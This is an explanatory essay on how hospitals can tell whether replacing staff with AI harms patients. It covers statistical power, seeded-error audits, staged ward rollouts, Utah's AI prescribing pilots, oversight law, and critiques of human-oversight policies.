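A hospital that goes ahead with a staff cut needs to find out whether it was a mistake while it can still get those people back. The death rate, the most obvious measure, varies too much from year to year in a single hospital to reveal harm of the size the staffing studies suggest.

### Why extra deaths may not show

Suppose a hospital admits 5,000 patients a year and 100 of them die. It then replaces some skilled staff, and the odds of death rise by 11%, about the increase associated with a 10-percentage-point fall in the share of professional nurses in the European study. About 111 patients would then die each year, 11 more than before.

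Chance alone moves the count by about that much. If nothing at the hospital changed, yearly deaths would have a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) and would fall between roughly 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. A hospital that compared the year before the cut with the year after would have only about an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant rise. It would have nearly a one-in-four chance of recording no more deaths after the cut than before, and managers could then truthfully say that mortality had not gone up.

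For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the hospital would need about 14 years of data from before the cut and 14 from after it. Alternatively, 14 such hospitals could make the same cut and pool one year of data from each side. These figures are optimistic, because influenza and changes in the kinds of patients admitted make real counts vary more than chance alone would. Comparing the hospitals with others that made no cut would account for a bad winter that affected them all. But deaths in the comparison hospitals also vary by chance, so the study would need about 27 hospitals in each group.

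The number of incident reports can fall because the people who leave no longer file them. If the departing technicians wrote 40 of a ward's 100 reports each year, the total could fall to 60 with no change in safety.

### What a fall in overrides can mean

When staff correct an AI's output, the software can record it, so a hospital can count these overrides every week. Unfortunately, the count depends on two things the hospital doesn't know:

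**correct overrides = cases × AI error rate × catch rate**

Suppose an AI writes 10,000 chart summaries every three months. Serious errors appear in 2% of them, and staff correct 60% of those errors. A year later, the number of corrections has halved.

| | Errors | Corrected | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| A year later, if the AI has improved | 100 | 60 | 40 |
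| A year later, if staff check less carefully | 200 | 60 | 140 |

The last two rows look identical on a dashboard. To tell them apart, the hospital can have a skilled person compare a random 1,000 of the summaries that nobody corrected with the full charts. That person should find about four errors if the AI has improved and about 14 if the checking has got worse. A seeded-error test would also separate them, since staff would catch about 36 of 60 planted errors in the first case and 18 in the second. Both tests are worth doing because the AI could improve while the staff get worse.

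Some overrides are staff mistakes, and a fall in those is welcome, so the auditor should also review a sample of overrides. The hospital should record the date of every software update.

Figures for how often doctors agree with an AI are just as ambiguous. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for long-term conditions in a pilot with the state of Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. In the other cases, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. The figure rose to 97% when renewals approved by either doctor were counted as appropriate.

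Doctors disagree with one another, so some of the original 9% were probably sound renewals. But seeking a second opinion only when the first doctor objects can only raise the share of renewals judged sound. A fairer method would also send a second doctor some of the renewals the first had approved. In addition, the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing a symptom it never asked about.

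### What to measure, and how often

No single measure is enough. The intervals below are suggestions for a medium-sized hospital, not the result of any trial.

| Measure | When | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Before the change, three months after, then twice a year | Whether staff notice the AI's mistakes | Staff may learn to recognise planted errors |
| Audit of cases nobody flagged | Monthly | Errors that the AI made and staff missed | The chart may not contain the evidence |
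| Time from alarm to someone at the bedside | All the time, reported monthly | Staff with too much to do | Doesn't show whether the response was right |
| Failure to rescue, pooled across hospitals | Yearly | Harm to patients | Slow, and depends on how hospitals record complications |
| Drills with the system off | Twice a year, at least one at night | Whether staff notice a failure and can work without the system | Too few drills for a precise figure |

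The hospital should report how many alarms took longer to answer than is safe, as well as the average response time. If staff answer 90 alarms in one minute each and ten alarms in ten minutes each, the average is 1.9 minutes, which looks fine despite the ten slow responses.

Failure to rescue is worth pooling across hospitals because it excludes many deaths that no monitoring could have prevented. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 100 deaths are among 600 patients with treatable complications, and all 11 extra deaths occur in that group. Eight hospitals, rather than 14, could then detect the rise with one year of data before the change and one year after. The advantage shrinks if some of the extra deaths occur outside that group.

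Some drills should be unannounced, because announced drills test only whether staff can cope once they know the system is down. For example, a simulated patient's monitor could freeze on a normal reading while an observer records how long it takes anyone to notice.

Bedside nurses should help design all this. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise says a hospital redesigning its emergency room needs to involve a triage nurse as well as a nurse who specialises in computing. He worries that tools developed without nurses will add to their work. This is one leader's opinion, but the advice takes little effort to follow, and a nurse who works nights will know which alarms are hardest to answer.

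An audit also needs someone who can recognise the right answer. Montefiore laid off its whole utilization review department, so it might have to rehire one of those employees to audit the new arrangement.

### Change a few wards at a time

If a hospital removes technicians from every ward on the same day, it can compare the results only with its own past. It could instead change two of its six wards every three months, in random order. Staff on all six would take the same seeded-error tests and response drills throughout, so a problem that affects the whole hospital would show up on the unchanged wards too. The comparison becomes less reliable if managers move nurses from the unchanged wards to help the others, so the hospital should record who worked where.

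Before changing the first ward, the hospital should write down the conditions under which it would bring the staff back. In the invented telemetry hospital, the plan led to more missed events unless nurses answered at least about 88% of alarms in time. The hospital could run 100 simulated alarms over three months and restore the technicians if nurses answered fewer than 85 in time. Under this rule, if the nurses' true rate is 80%, the hospital would have an 87% chance of restoring the technicians. If the true rate is 90%, it would have a 4% chance of restoring them unnecessarily. With only 20 alarms and a cut-off of 17, those chances become 59% and 13%, so a hospital that runs too few drills will often make the wrong decision.

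The rule should also cover missing data. If nobody has run the drills by the agreed date, the technicians return until somebody does. Otherwise a busy hospital can avoid bringing them back by not running the drills.

These conditions only work if the hospital still has technicians it can bring back. It could keep their wages in its budget until the last ward has passed, and use technicians from the first wards to fill empty shifts on the others. A committee that includes people who opposed the cut should be in charge of the rule and see the results, because managers who set the threshold afterwards can always find a reason to continue.

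### Utah withdraws its doctors in stages

Utah is testing a staged withdrawal of this kind for a much simpler task. Under a one-year pilot that began in October, adults with mild to moderate acne can get a prescription through Nolla Health's app without seeing a doctor. They upload photographs of their face, and the software chooses from pre-approved topical treatments. Prices start at $4.99 a month, and the pilot has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

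ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The software then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. Accounts differ on whether the daily reviews end with the 500th patient or cover roughly 500 more after the first 100, as in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

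This arrangement suits acne treatment. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier cases, so a physician might object to about four of the first 100 prescriptions. A patient may already have the wrong cream when the physician objects at the daily review, but can usually stop using it before it does much damage. On a telemetry ward, a next-day review would come too late to help a patient whose heart had stopped.

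The checking isn't independent of Nolla, because the company's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The pilot also doesn't cut staff. Nolla presents the app as care for people who would otherwise wait a long time or get no care, so the fair comparison for many of its patients may be no treatment.

### What a sample can detect

The chance that a review includes at least one example of an error is:

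**chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)ⁿ**

where *n* is the number of cases reviewed. The published accounts don't give the size of Nolla's weekly sample, so the last column assumes 20 cases a week for a year.

| How often the error occurs | 100 patients | 500 patients | 1,040 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | More than 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

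Reviewing the first 100 patients can therefore show that the software is badly wrong, but not that it is free of rare, serious errors. If the app served 1,000 patients a week and made a dangerous mistake for one in 1,000, it would harm or endanger about 52 people a year, and the weekly samples would probably include one of them. The table also assumes that the physician recognises every error. A physician who notices only half of them would need to review twice as many cases.

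Weekly samples are better at detecting a sudden, common fault. If an update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one wrong prescription in the first week. Nolla could improve the odds by reviewing more of the patients who are not getting better. It can already identify them, because patients report their progress every week and those with poor results go to a clinician.

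Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians in the larger renewal pilot review the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that second phase. The difference matters for rare errors. If mistakes occur in one in 1,000 cases, a review of all 1,000 patients has a 63% chance of including at least one, while a review of 100 has a 10% chance.

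Utah's renewal pilot can move to its next phase only after the software has shown consistent safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and after seven months it was still in its first phase. The state can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The company must send monthly reports with agreement rates, complaints and a random selection of cases. A hospital could apply nearly the same terms to its own staff cuts.

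In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, which they said kept the pilot at the normal standard of care. The Utah Department of Commerce's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, noted that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the state did not yet have good evidence of benefits. The pilot was small and had run for about three months, so the absence of reported incidents is only weak evidence of safety.

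Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the state in March for planning no independent evaluation. The state has since begun one. The commentary also noted that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems. Even if the software handles every renewal perfectly, those visits may disappear, along with whatever doctors would have noticed during them. Agreement rates can't reveal such a loss, so the state would have to follow the patients' other conditions to measure it.

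### What laws and contracts require

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Adam Hart needed roughly these things in Nevada, where he had the competence but not the authority.

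Neither article is in force yet for these systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment this year delayed the chapter's first three sections, which contain both articles. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so software that interprets heart rhythms would normally be covered from the later date. A duty to support staff's understanding of AI already applies. A tool that only sends paperwork to insurers may not count as high-risk.

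The Act also doesn't specify how many overseers a hospital needs or what share of errors they have to catch. It sets a number only for identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people generally have to confirm a match separately. A European hospital could remove half its nurses and still comply, provided the rest were competent and had enough support to do the job. The support requirement might limit such cuts, but courts and regulators have yet to interpret it.

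In the United States, state laws that mention AI mostly protect titles and particular decisions. Oregon's House Bill 2748, from 2025, bars the use of the title "nurse" for software. California's Senate Bill 1120, from 2024, requires a qualified person, not AI alone, to decide when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. That law would protect a human reviewer at the insurer, but not a hospital nurse like those at Montefiore, who made the patient's case to the insurer. The laws that most directly limit the replacement of nurses are California's and Oregon's caps on the number of patients per nurse. These caps apply no matter what software a hospital buys, but they don't protect telemetry technicians.

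Utah's pilots work by suspending state rules, but Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed federal approval, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all. Utah has become stricter about liability. Stanford Law School noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for its system, but the Utah Department of Commerce's newer *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from doing the same. A company has a stronger reason to look for errors if it has to pay for the harm they cause.

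Union contracts can be more specific than laws. This year, New York nurses won a requirement that Montefiore meet with their union if AI reduces staffing, but it applies here only if Datavant's tool counts as AI. Prism (2026) reports that Datavant's website describes it as an AI platform, and that a hospital spokesperson did not address whether the program uses AI. Even if the nurses win their grievance, the requirement to meet would not oblige Montefiore to keep any staff.

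A better clause would apply whenever technology or an outside contractor takes over work that members do, so nobody has to argue about what counts as AI. It would require the hospital to share catch rates and response times from before the change, and to restore posts if either later became worse than an agreed level. Hospitals would resist this, with some reason, because it would also slow harmless changes.

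### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can make things worse. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice. He also argues that the policies nevertheless make a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, then blame the employee who was supposed to be checking when something goes wrong.

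Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that tests support the proposed form of oversight. He then wants the public to be able to review and reject that case. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms run alone.

One reply is that imperfect oversight can still prevent harm. Clinical officers in Kenya didn't act on 42% of the AI's harmful advice, and nobody else would have stopped it. Green could answer that this supports oversight only if the hospital would have used the tool anyway. If the promise of a human check persuaded the hospital to buy the tool, then it is partly because of that promise that officers acted on the other 58%.

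Other writers have tried to specify what would make oversight work. Sterz and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Laux (2023) proposes in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that institutions check the overseers and limit how long they hold the role. These proposals answer Green's complaint about vague rules, but a hospital would still have to test whether its own staff meet the conditions.

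Margondai and colleagues are more optimistic about the human role. They accept that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, and conclude that people should do less routine work and more specifying and verifying. They also admit that this change is barely visible yet in data on real jobs. Green thinks people are bad at verifying, so the proposal depends on training and testing them for it.

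Green was writing about governments, and many of his examples are decisions such as bail, where nobody may ever learn the right answer. Hospitals are better placed to test the people overseeing their AI. Utah told its medical board that the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every refill, which is the kind of assurance Green distrusts. The state could check it by adding invented renewal requests with known mistakes to the physicians' queue and counting how many they approve.
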